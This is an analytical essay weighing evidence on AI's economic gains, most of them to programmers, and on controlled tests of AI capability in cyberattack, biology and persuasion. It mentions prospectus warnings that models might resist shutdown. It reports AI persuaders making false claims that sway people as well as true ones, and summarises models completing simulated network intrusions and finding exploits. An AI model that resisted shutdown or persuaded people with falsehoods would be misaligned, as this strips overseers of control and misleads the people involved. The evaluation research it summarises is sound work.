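A company's warning that its model is dangerous can be weak evidence of danger even if the company benefits from giving it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The company would warn of the danger 90% of the time if it were real, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. By Bayes' rule, the warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the chance from 20% to about 27%. The warning would be evidence against the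 danger only if companies were more likely to give one when the danger was not real than when it was.

Anthropic's share sale offers a partial test of whether talk of danger is mainly meant for investors. If it is, it should be loudest in the prospectus. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, says Anthropic instead plays the danger down "quite a lot" in the filing and tries to sound like a normal business. But Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* counts about 80 pages of risk factors in the prospectus, against 48 on the business itself, including warnings that models might "resist shutdown". These warnings are compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, because companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus so that shareholders can't sue them later. Such legal caution doesn't show that Anthropic is either exaggerating the danger or admitting to it.

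Anthropic pitches investors on its rapid progress. According to Mowshowitz, its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that rivals will beat it if it doesn't. Its claims about acceleration therefore need more checking than its warnings do. METR's heavily redacted report on the company's faster progress came out two weeks before its shares began trading.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own earlier figure was 1.7, a little below METR's 1.9, so the company had not exaggerated on this point. METR also dismissed the most flattering evidence, the informal staff polls on Slack, as very weak. But Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR is confident that computing power does not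 explain it. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the missing data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, said the debate needs far more and better evidence.

Some of the loudest warnings come from people with no model to sell, including Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, so a sales motive can't explain those warnings. But these people are not fully independent witnesses, because they belong to a small circle that shares many premises. Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has given a similar warning.

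The practical remedy is inspection by people the companies can't refuse. Anthropic has promised six METR staff members "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, but METR still has access only at the company's discretion. Mother Jones contrasts this with the independence required of bank examiners.

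## Whether the gains have gone mainly to programmers

Anthropic's customers pay nearly the full cost of the service, but sales figures do not show which of them benefit, or how. Paul Taylor, a university professor who began programming as a student, argues in the London Review of Books that programming is a special case. He writes that people in medicine, law and banking are still discussing possibilities, while in programming "the technology works, and the jobs are disappearing". If he is right, language models could remain in use among programmers and still do little for everyone else.

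"Gain" here can mean use (how much people use the models), output (how much more they produce), profit (what companies keep) or value to users (what the help is worth to them, whether or not anyone pays for it). For example, a programmer who writes code twice as fast raises output, but not profit if the employer sells no more software.

### Who uses the models

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports based on automatically classified samples of Claude conversations. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sorted conversations by what they produced. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. These figures leave out Claude Code, the company's programming agent, so they understate programming. Anthropic also matches each conversation to the occupation that normally does the task. By that measure, computer and mathematical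 jobs account for roughly 30% of usage, compared with 4% of American employment.

Programming makes up a far smaller share of ChatGPT use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of about 1.1 million conversations and found that 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming. Most messages asked for practical advice, information or help with writing, and about 70% were unrelated to work.

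Much of the difference comes from who the customers are. Anthropic concentrates on businesses and sells a popular coding tool, while ChatGPT reached the general public first. The ChatGPT study also covered only consumer accounts, so it missed programmers who use OpenAI's models through an employer's account or inside other software. Its data ended in mid-2025, before coding agents became widely used.

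Counting messages also understates the importance of programmers, who delegate whole tasks to agents more than most people do. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so contains one human instruction. A count of messages would give the chat user 13 times the weight for the same kind of product.

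Measuring use by computing power would increase programmers' share. Among work conversations, one about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as the median, while one asking for an explanation uses about a fifth as many. Building an app therefore takes at least 15 times as much computing as an explanation, so programmers could be a minority of users and still account for most of the computing.

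Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, but people were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share came to some 750 million a week.

Programming's share of use is highest where a model is new. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people in lower-adoption countries lean towards coding, while use is more varied in countries that use Claude heavily. Use also broadens over time. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's main website, and that personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations in three months. Long-standing users were more likely to ask about AI research or revising manuscripts, and newer users about sports scores and party food. Some of the broadening is only apparent, because programmers were moving from the website to Claude Code.

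Most people who use language models are not programmers, and most requests are not for code. But programmers use the models far more, relative to their numbers, than other people do.

### How much more programmers produce

The most reliable evidence on output comes from experiments that assign access to AI at random, since people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three such experiments, covering 4,867 developers at large companies. Developers with access to an early assistant that suggested the next lines of code completed about 26% more tasks.

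*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a smaller but more demanding trial by METR. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

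The developers knew their code extremely well, so they often took longer to check a model's suggestion than to write the right line themselves. We can infer little from the result about beginners or unfamiliar programs, and the models dated from early 2025. But the result is a good reason to distrust what programmers say about their own speed.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more people, and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and AI presumably helped most on those tasks.

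Studies of ordinary work avoid that problem and find much larger effects. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests was 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which other developers can accept or reject. Counting pull requests comes closer to measuring finished work than counting lines of code, but a request can be anything from a corrected spelling to a month's work, and agents make small requests very easy to produce.

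The largest figure comes from Anthropic. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company said in an amended share prospectus that code contributed per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions in September. The figure does not show that engineers became 45 times as productive. METR put the speed-up in Anthropic's overall progress at a factor of 1.9. Even an accurate count of code measures only its volume, and good programmers often improve a program by deleting code.

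#### From written code to software that people use

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. It raised releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

| Stage | Level, if 100 is the level without AI |
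|---|---|
| Coding activity | up to 280 |
| Releases | 130 |
| Downloads | no matching rise |

Most of the first drop needs no special explanation. Suppose that writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part k times as fast. Releases can then come faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If coding became 2.8 times as fast and made up 36% of the work, releases would rise by 30%. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, testing it, and getting colleagues to agree. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. This is only an illustration, because the study's 180% is an upper figure and producing more code is not the same as coding faster, but it shows that a huge gain in coding and a modest gain in products can both be real.

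At Anthropic, human attention is now the slow part of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. By August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Yet the agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If an agent works for a fifth of a session, a model that is twice as fast shortens the session by 10%. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

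Some of the new code also creates work for later, which programmers call technical debt. Taylor describes a test in which a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had 18 models maintain software over time. Claude Opus 4.6 did twice as well as its nearest rival but still introduced errors in a quarter of the simulations. He also cites a survey of 211 million lines of code by the company GitClear, which found that poor coding practices were becoming more common. Measures of coding activity count both the faulty change and its later repair.

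The drop from releases to downloads has a different cause. People have limited time to try new software, so additional releases mostly compete for the same users. If releases rise by 30% and total downloads stay flat, the average release gets 23% fewer downloads. The download figures show that the public has not wanted much more software. But they don't measure the value of the extra code inside organisations, because they leave out programs that banks, armies and AI laboratories write for their own use, such as a bank's program for checking its payments.

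### Experiments in other kinds of work

Taylor's contrast between programming and everything else was too strong even when he wrote, because controlled studies had already found gains in other jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and agents with it solved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents gained most. The best agents gained little speed, and their work got slightly worse, perhaps because they followed suggestions worse than their own ideas.

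The effect is larger for writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their texts higher. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model released in 2024, raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks, but it invented some facts.

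The medical evidence is mixed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study that OpenAI helped to run, compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant over 39,849 patient visits in Kenya. The assistant ran in the background and warned clinicians about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries.

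Members of the public fared much worse. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, and did no better than a control group that used whatever they would normally use. They left out important details, or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. As with code, people benefited less than the model's performance on its own would suggest.

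In trials of the AI tools of 2022 to 2024, programmers' gains do not stand out. Their 26% gain lies between those of support staff and writers, although the measures differ too much for an exact ranking. Coding agents may since have put programmers well ahead, but few trials have tested equally capable agents in law offices or hospitals, so the apparent lead is partly due to programmers having been studied more. Wilmers and colleagues found slight evidence that the lead will narrow. They followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that sales staff closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts as they adopted new AI tools. This evidence is much weaker than a trial, because the models, the company and its customers were all changing during those months and Anthropic's staff are not typical.

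Gains are also smaller across ordinary jobs than on single tasks. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but their pay and recorded hours did not measurably change.

### Profits outside technology

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo Global Management, claims in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Slok wrote the note on 24 October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown ‘Zero’ Payoff Outside Tech* (2026).

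Slok compares seven technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Revenue per employee at the seven rose from about $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000, according to InfoCom's *Apollo* (2026), while at the rest it has stayed near $550,000 for seven years. Profit margins at the seven rose from around 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, in figures that Fortune (2026) took from an earlier note by Slok, while margins at the others stayed around 10%. In *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, Slok (2026) puts margins in consumer staples near 6% and says that health care margins have halved since 2015.

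These figures are good evidence that AI has not transformed corporate profits, but "zero" goes further than they can. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 37% of firms reported that AI had some effect on their earnings before interest and taxes. Suppose that each of them had raised its profits by 5%, and that a typical margin is 10%. The average margin would then rise by

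0.37 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.185 percentage points,

which nobody could pick out on Slok's charts. The survey does not say that the gains were that large, and firms may flatter themselves. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. Still, its trend supports Slok. The share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were extending agents across their business rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share reporting any effect on earnings did not move.

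Profit also excludes gains that companies pass on to customers. If every supermarket cut its costs with AI, competition would push prices down, and shoppers would benefit while margins and revenue per worker stayed flat. The margins of the 493 would therefore reflect competition as much as AI.

Slok's figures also don't show that the gains went to programmers. Nvidia makes its money selling chips to companies building AI, and several of the seven cut thousands of jobs in 2022 and 2023, which raises revenue per worker even without AI. Banks, insurers and retailers among the 493 employ many programmers, so if faster coding reliably raised profits, some of the increase should appear there too. Slok's evidence therefore counts against large profits from using AI for coding as well as for other work, at least among companies that buy AI rather than sell it.

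The boom in building AI is visible in national statistics. Slok (2026), in *The Daily Spark*, estimates that AI investment accounted for roughly 1.3 percentage points of about 2% American growth over three quarters, or 65% of it. He warns that the figure does not subtract imports, and many of the chips come from abroad. A data centre adds to national income when a company builds it, even if no one later finds a good use for it.

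Slok thinks companies are starting to treat AI spending as a cost to keep down. TechRadar's *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* quotes his explanation that AI "does not understand accountability, trust, culture, unwritten rules". A simpler explanation is that most companies have not let agents do enough to save much money. In the survey that PYMNTS reports, 89% of executives used agents somewhere in the business, but 78% would let them only read company systems, and 2% would let them run routine work unsupervised.

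The delay may be temporary. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after firms had spent years reorganising around computers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Slok thought a similar lag was possible with AI but did not commit to that view. The computer precedent makes flat margins in 2026 unsurprising, but it doesn't show that they will rise. Slok (2026) observed in June that the market value of AI companies depends on the promise that margins will rise.

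### What users get, and what programmers keep

Many of the benefits don't appear in company accounts. In the survey accompanying Anthropic's June report, 86% of respondents said AI had made their work faster, 82% said it had widened what they could do, and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work. Programmers alone can't account for these answers, since people in computer and mathematical jobs made up only roughly 30% of respondents. Even if all of them reported gains in both speed and quality, at least about 80% of the other respondents must have reported a gain in speed, and at least about 56% a gain in quality.

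The survey covered about 9,700 people who used Claude regularly, so it left out those who had tried it and given up. METR's trial also showed how wrong people can be about their own speed. But help with a medical question or a difficult letter is valuable even if it saves no time.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated what generative AI is worth to its users. They offered people money to give it up for a month and found that the average user wanted $98. For 82 million American users, that comes to about $96 billion a year, close to their published total. Almost none of this value appears in national income, because most people used the free versions. The total is very rough, because people find it hard to name such a price and can more easily go a month without AI if a colleague still has it. Still, it suggests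 that a large part of the benefit has gone to ordinary users.

Programmers themselves may be keeping little of the gain from AI. Taylor reports that a British job site listed 5,698 permanent jobs mentioning software engineering in the six months to April 2026, down from 10,858 two years earlier. At Anthropic, junior roles fell from 27% of technical hiring to 9%, according to Business Today. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring also hurt the market for programmers, so AI may not be the main cause. And Slok argued in November that AI creates far more jobs than it displaces, partly by making it easier to start a business. Even so, if one engineer can do the work of two, the benefit may go to the employer, to customers, or to managers who now write code themselves.

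### Mathematics and science

The clearest gains outside software are in pure mathematics, where, as in programming, a computer can check some of the results. The most famous case is the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) is much broader. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which was also behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

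Many of the manuscripts come with computer-checked proofs in Lean, and OpenAI said that the results without one could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) lists a special case of the Hodge conjecture among the results. The full conjecture is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

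When a proof is written in Lean, as with the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians need to check little more than the formal statement. Otherwise they must read the whole argument, which can take a specialist weeks or months. If each manuscript took one mathematician two weeks, checking 722 would take about 28 years of work. Mathematicians could soon have the same problem as Anthropic's engineers, who cannot read everything their agents produce. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematicians have learned from them.

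Laboratory science is harder to judge because checking results requires slow experiments. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) reported an apparent advance in biology. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The enzyme system may be real and important either way. The dispute is about how much of the discovery to credit to Claude, and therefore whether the AI did the science or was a good assistant to the scientists who did.

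In one test of AI research, agents managed the coding but not the science. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two papers that were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both sets of results. Two cases is a very small sample, and the models have improved since July, but the results fit METR's finding that models are still poor at judging what is worth doing.

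Most scientists seem to use the models for data analysis, much of which is programming by people who would not call themselves programmers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis accounted for 33.7% of all sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Scientists ranked having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Even if the gains are confined to code, they reach people who don't write code for a living. For example, a biologist who once waited a month for a colleague to write an analysis can now get one in an afternoon.

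### From a narrow gain to strategic weight

Even if the sceptics are right that nearly all the benefit goes to software, AI could still be strategically important. Britain's codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park employed about 10,000 people at its peak and sold nothing, so its value would not have shown up in British profit margins in 1943. Yet the messages it decrypted helped convoys avoid German submarines. An activity's strategic importance depends on how much else relies on it, and aircraft, missiles, power grids, telephone networks and AI research itself all rely on software.

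Suppose AI makes software work three times as fast. By the earlier formula, a ten-year missile programme that spends 20% of its time on software shrinks to 8.7 years, because engineers must still build and test the hardware. If software takes up 90% of the time needed to prepare a cyberattack, a ten-week job shrinks to four weeks. These shares are invented, but the contrast is realistic. Faster coding should affect computer intrusion and AI research much sooner than it affects tanks or ships.

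Attackers also avoid some of the problems that shrink coding gains before they reach the public. An intelligence service doesn't need customers to download its program, and because it may use the program only once, it doesn't need code that others can maintain for years. Defenders, however, have to write a repair, test it, and install it on every vulnerable machine. Taylor, who has worked with the ageing computers of Britain's National Health Service, doubts that repairs for the flaws AI discovers will reach them all quickly.

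A narrow gain gives a state an advantage only if rivals don't have it too. If programmers in two countries both become twice as fast, neither country may be better off relative to the other. Rivals can buy or download much the same models, so a lasting advantage would have to come from models that a laboratory keeps to itself or from better use of the same ones. Equal tools can still put both sides in more danger if they help attackers more than defenders, but that wouldn't give either side a decisive advantage.

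Still, it is hard to name a country that has gained power relative to a rival because its programmers work faster. This is consistent with Ding's theory, since the flat margins Slok reports suggest that diffusion has barely begun. Slok expects the wider economic effects to stay "very limited" as long as agents are confined to a small part of the economy.

This reply is a strong answer today to Aschenbrenner's forecast of sudden superiority, and it will get stronger each year that coding speeds up and nothing else does. It is weaker as a claim that military effects must wait for economic ones. In the Gulf War of 1991, computer-guided bombs and satellite navigation helped an American-led coalition defeat a large army in six weeks, several years before computers showed up in the productivity statistics. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs were guided. However, American forces had first used laser-guided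 bombs in Vietnam more than twenty years earlier, and needed most of that time to build the aircraft, train the crews and work out how to fight with them.

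## Controlled tests of cyberattack, biology and persuasion

If faster coding gives states new power, that power should show up first in computer intrusion. Researchers have directly tested models' ability to break into computers, help people make biological weapons and change people's minds, all of which worry governments.

### A simulated company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

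A real attack combines many such break-ins. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

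AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first network in six of ten attempts. The model also finished a second network, which includes industrial equipment, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in three of ten attempts, so the skill is not limited to one company's models.

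Ten attempts say little about how often a model would succeed in the long run. One way to see this is to keep every true success rate p that could plausibly have produced three successes in ten:

|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10).

The right-hand side is the usual 95% margin for chance. Solving for p gives a range from 11% to 60%. For six successes the range is 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. Even the claim that Mythos Preview was the first model able to finish is slightly uncertain. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but a model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail ten in a row about one time in nine.

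Three successes are enough to show that the model can complete the attack. Even an 11% success rate is useful to someone who can keep trying, since ten attempts would give a 69% chance of at least one success.

The bigger limitation is that the network had no security software or staff defending it. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of raising an alert that ended the attack. Only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a success rate of 30% would drop to about 6%. The 5% is made up, but the calculation shows why AISI claims only that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access.

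Progress in hacking is easier to establish than the level models have reached. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but the margin is unclear because the test contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The 32-step network is also close to its limit as a test. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it.

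### What "Critical" means

OpenAI rates its models against its own danger thresholds, the highest of which is Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was at this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it.

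Some of the evidence is weak. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it had memorized.

A more demanding test involved widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating system's core, both with strong protections, and let it work without hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. It took less than 12 hours for the operating system and 29 hours for the browser. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

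Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports less dramatic results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest class. It did better on challenges that Irregular had classed as hard (39%) than on medium ones (30%), so predicted difficulty is a poor guide to how well a model will do.

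Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's label. Both findings could be right, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" such systems, and its expert assessment describes two. OpenAI appears to have chosen the label out of caution, based on strong but limited evidence.

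Critical also describes what the model can do when users have the right tools and access, which most customers don't get. It is a threshold of skill and includes no estimate of damage. The worst cases OpenAI plans for include disruption of critical infrastructure and a break-in to international financial systems costing billions of dollars.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the one large randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work in biology. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of materials, but were trained only in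 safety.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
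| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three tasks | 69% | 55% |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

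Partial progress suggests more clearly that AI helped. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how to hold the equipment. Those with AI found it less helpful by the end than in the second week.

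None of this shows that today's models are safe. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its participants had four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A trial with 153 volunteers is also too small to detect the sort of change that matters most, such as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in an attacker's chance of causing an epidemic. If ten attackers a year tried, that rise would mean about one success every fifty years instead of one a century.

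The trial doesn't support the nuclear comparison either. Even at the top of the confidence interval, AI would raise completion from 6.6% to about 17%. The exercises were separate, used a harmless virus, and took place in a laboratory that someone else had set up and stocked. A person who wanted a weapon would have to set up and stock the laboratory, do the laboratory work, and do more besides, all without being caught.

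### Known agents and new ones

Developers have no trial like this one for newer models, so they rely mainly on written tests to decide how to treat them. OpenAI uses two thresholds for biology, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering work without people. OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical.

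Astra passed OpenAI's mark on three of the four tests for High. In one, it scored 56% on 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, while a score of 31% would put a person in about the top fifth of experts. It passed another, on unwritten laboratory knowledge, only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised its score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% mark. This is a sensible precaution, since a model may refuse questions it could answer, but it makes the pass less convincing.

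Hong's trial suggests a further discount. The models in it already did well on written biology tests, and their users mostly failed anyway.

For new biological agents, OpenAI had Astra predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect what it does. Astra fell short of OpenAI's pass marks on all four tests. OpenAI calls these marks preliminary, and for three of the tests it set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

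Anthropic made the same distinction in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It judged that its models had reached its threshold for help with known agents but not the one for novel weapons. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This assessment is more relevant to states than the novice trial is, because a state programme already has trained staff and laboratories.

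### Fourteen minutes of conversation

The firmest results concern persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, most of them on British political questions, with 6,923 people in total. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't say whether the other party was a human or an AI. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

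The most persuasive humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped pick the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap. The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of a minute and a half.

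AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it says. Its normal replies ran to 294 words and came almost at once, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour. They gave people £1 and had either an AI or a canvasser ask them to donate it to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI 21p more.

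Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the political experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers detected no effect on a second donation.

A lasting shift of two points would interest any campaign manager, though a point on an attitude scale is not a percentage point of votes. But the people in the study had volunteered for paid surveys and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. To hold conversations of that length with a million voters, a government would need about 233,000 hours of their time. AI removes the cost of employing canvassers, but the government would still have to get voters to reply.

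### Beside a nuclear weapon

| | Scale | Speed | Certainty | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | A city per bomb | Under an hour from launch | High, after many test explosions | Very little after launch, so states rely on deterrence |
| AI cyberattack | So far in tests, one small network or one program at a time | Hours or days to prepare | 11% to 60% for the first success, with no defenders | Repairs, monitoring, backups |
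| AI help with biology | Nothing harmful shown; the worst case is a pandemic | Weeks or months | Unknown | Control of materials, early detection, vaccines |
| AI persuasion | About 13 points at first, 2 after some months | Minutes per person | Reliable on average, not for any one person | Rival arguments, or closing the chat |

Of the three, only biology has a worst case comparable in scale to nuclear war, because a disease can spread by itself. The evidence is also thinnest for biology. A contagious disease is a poor tool of state power, since it can't be aimed and may spread back to the country that released it. If AI did make contagious bioweapons easy to build, it would resemble nuclear weapons much more as a danger to everyone than as a means of winning a dispute.

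States could certainly use cyberattacks, by contrast, to coerce a rival, but nothing in these tests comes near the destruction of a city. The best argument for comparing cyberattacks to nuclear weapons is that many machines run the same software. A flaw in a popular browser exists on every machine that runs it, and an attacker with a self-spreading program could hit them all in a day, whereas a warhead destroys one place.

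Such a cyberattack would still be much less reliable than a nuclear strike. Military planners can predict roughly how much damage a warhead will do to an airfield, but they can't test a hidden flaw in an enemy's air defences without revealing it, and an ordinary software update may remove the flaw just before the attack. Most victims with good backups could also restore their systems.

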